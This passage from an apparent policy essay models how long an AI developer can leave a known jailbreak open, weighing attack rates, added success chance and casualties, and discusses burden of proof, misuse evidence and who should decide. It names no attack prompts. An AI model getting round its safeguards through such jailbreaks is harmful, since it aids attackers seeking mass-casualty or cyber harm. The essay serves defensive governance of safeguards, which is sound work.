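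### How long a jailbreak can stay open

A much simpler calculation gives a deadline. It is illustrative, and all the numbers below are invented:

longest time open = B / (a × Δp × D)

B is the harm budget, the expected number of deaths the developer will accept from leaving the jailbreak open. As before, a is the number of serious attempts per year. Δp is how much the jailbreak increases each attempt's chance of success, and D is the number of deaths if an attempt succeeds. The answer is in years.

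With a budget of 1 expected death, 2 attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success, a jailbreak that adds 0.0005 to each attempt's chance of success causes 10 expected deaths a year. It can then stay open for a tenth of a year, or 36.5 days. If a stronger model raises the added chance to 0.005, the limit falls to 3.65 days.

The developer also has to subtract the time a fix takes. If a new classifier takes two weeks, as it did for Anthropic in June, work for the weaker model has to start within about 22 days. For the stronger one, the developer can't finish in time even if it starts immediately, so it needs an interim measure, such as sending a whole class of requests to a weaker model.

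The result depends enormously on the guesses.

| Attempts per year | Added chance of success | Deaths per success | Longest time open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.00005 | 1,000 | 40 years |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 10,000 | 36.5 days |
| 2 | 0.005 | 10,000 | 3.65 days |
| 8 | 0.005 | 100,000 | About 2 hours |

Reasonable experts could defend any of these rows, so the number of days is not a measurement. The calculation is more reliable for comparisons. If the added chance rises tenfold, the time falls to a tenth, whatever the other numbers are. A developer that was willing to tolerate a jailbreak for a year on the old model should then tolerate it for only about five weeks on the new one.

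Uncertainty about the chance shortens the time the jailbreak can stay open, because expected harm depends on the average chance. Suppose the developer thinks 0.0005 and 0.005 are equally likely. The average is 0.00275, which allows 6.6 days. If the developer averaged the two time limits instead, it would allow 20 days, and the expected harm would be three times the budget.

The budget should also cover all open jailbreaks together. If two jailbreaks give an attacker the same help, closing only one achieves nothing, so each has an added chance of zero while the other is open. A developer that assessed them separately could tolerate both forever. It should instead compare the present situation with having closed both.

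The formula assumes that harm builds up at a constant rate and stops when the developer closes the jailbreak. Slow attacks may be less urgent than the formula implies, as the three months in the simulation suggest. But an attacker who copies everything useful on the first day keeps it after the fix, so a short delay is more harmful than the formula predicts.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is this uncertain, the developer's default often determines the outcome. The default can be to fix a jailbreak unless someone shows that it is harmless, or to tolerate it unless someone shows that it is harmful.

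Tolerating a jailbreak by default fails badly for rare catastrophes. If there are 2 attempts a year and the jailbreak adds 0.005 to each attempt's chance of success, it would cause one extra success per century on average. There is about a 90% chance of seeing none in ten years, even though the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. A clean record over a few months is therefore almost no evidence of safety. The attempts would also be hard to notice, since at 2 a year there is an 82% chance that none begins in a given 36.5-day period.

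Records of misuse are more informative where attacks are common. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. If many such attackers know about a cyber jailbreak but hardly any use it, that is some evidence that the jailbreak isn't worth much to them. There have been far fewer attempted biological attacks to learn from.

Trials can't settle this directly either. To be 95% confident that the added chance is below 0.0005, a developer would need about 6,000 participants to try the task with the jailbreak and all fail, whereas the Active Site laboratory trial had 153 participants. So if "shown harmless" meant measuring such a small probability, no jailbreak would pass. A more realistic requirement is to show that the jailbroken model fails at a step the attacker needs, or that it adds nothing to tools the attacker already has.

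Fixing jailbreaks by default has the opposite problem in dual-use work. Help with finding vulnerabilities serves attackers as well as defenders, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, so nobody can show that it is harmless. A developer that closed every jailbreak that allows this would steadily take useful help away from defenders, as Anthropic did with its June classifier. That loss would affect many people every day, while other tools may make the blocked attack just as easy.

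FAR.AI's minimum standard comes close to requiring a fix by default for jailbreaks that help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. This seems right for weapons. For cyberattacks, it is defensible if graders count only something like working malware as usable help, but too strict if they count every explanation of a software flaw.

The better default therefore depends on what the jailbreak unblocks. If one success could kill thousands and few legitimate users need the output, the developer should have to show that leaving the jailbreak open is safe. If defenders routinely need the same output and attackers can get it elsewhere, anyone who wants the jailbreak blocked should have to show that it gives attackers meaningful extra help. The developer should bear the burden for ransomware, as for weapons, because defenders seldom need a model to write it. The burden should also move when circumstances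 change. Once a dual-use jailbreak produces something that no public tool can, the developer can no longer argue that attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

A developer might label almost anything dual-use to get the easier default. This is harder if the company has published its list of permitted and prohibited uses before the dispute.

### Who should decide

Developers mostly decide for themselves what evidence ends toleration. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables and don't guarantee to act, even when the tester is FAR.AI, which tests models for many of them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that company safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)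 gave OpenAI only 25% for proof that its deployment measures would be sufficient, because the company leaves its Safety Advisory Group to judge that later.

Staff who run the safeguards are well placed to decide about minor jailbreaks, and an outside committee would only slow them down. But if a jailbreak could contribute to mass deaths, the people responsible for the product's launch shouldn't be able to extend its toleration alone. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer would be a suitable person to involve. Clymer and colleagues apply similar reasoning to red-teamers, who in their example are paid for breaking the safeguards and hold no shares in the company.

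Outside reviewers are more independent, but they may be too slow to make the decision. Anthropic's current policy asks external reviewers of a Risk Report to publish their comments within 30 days, which is too long for a jailbreak with a limit of 3.65 days. Reviewers could instead approve the list of events, the tests and the deadlines in advance, and later check whether staff acted on them. Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers would suit this role because they exclude organisations with a financial interest in the company and people with close personal relationships there.

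Reopening a decision should be easier than extending it. A researcher who finds the technique on a public forum, or an employee who notices that the monitoring has failed, should be able to trigger a review by submitting evidence of a listed event. This requirement would keep the number of reviews manageable. An extension should require a new test on the current model. Otherwise, the developer would be renewing a judgment about a model that most people have stopped using.

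Some events, such as the discovery of a stronger attack method, affect every developer at once. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. These meetings could prompt all developers to reopen decisions that assumed the old methods. They would also help with a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. One company closing it alone would achieve little, but a government can ask them all to close it by the same date.
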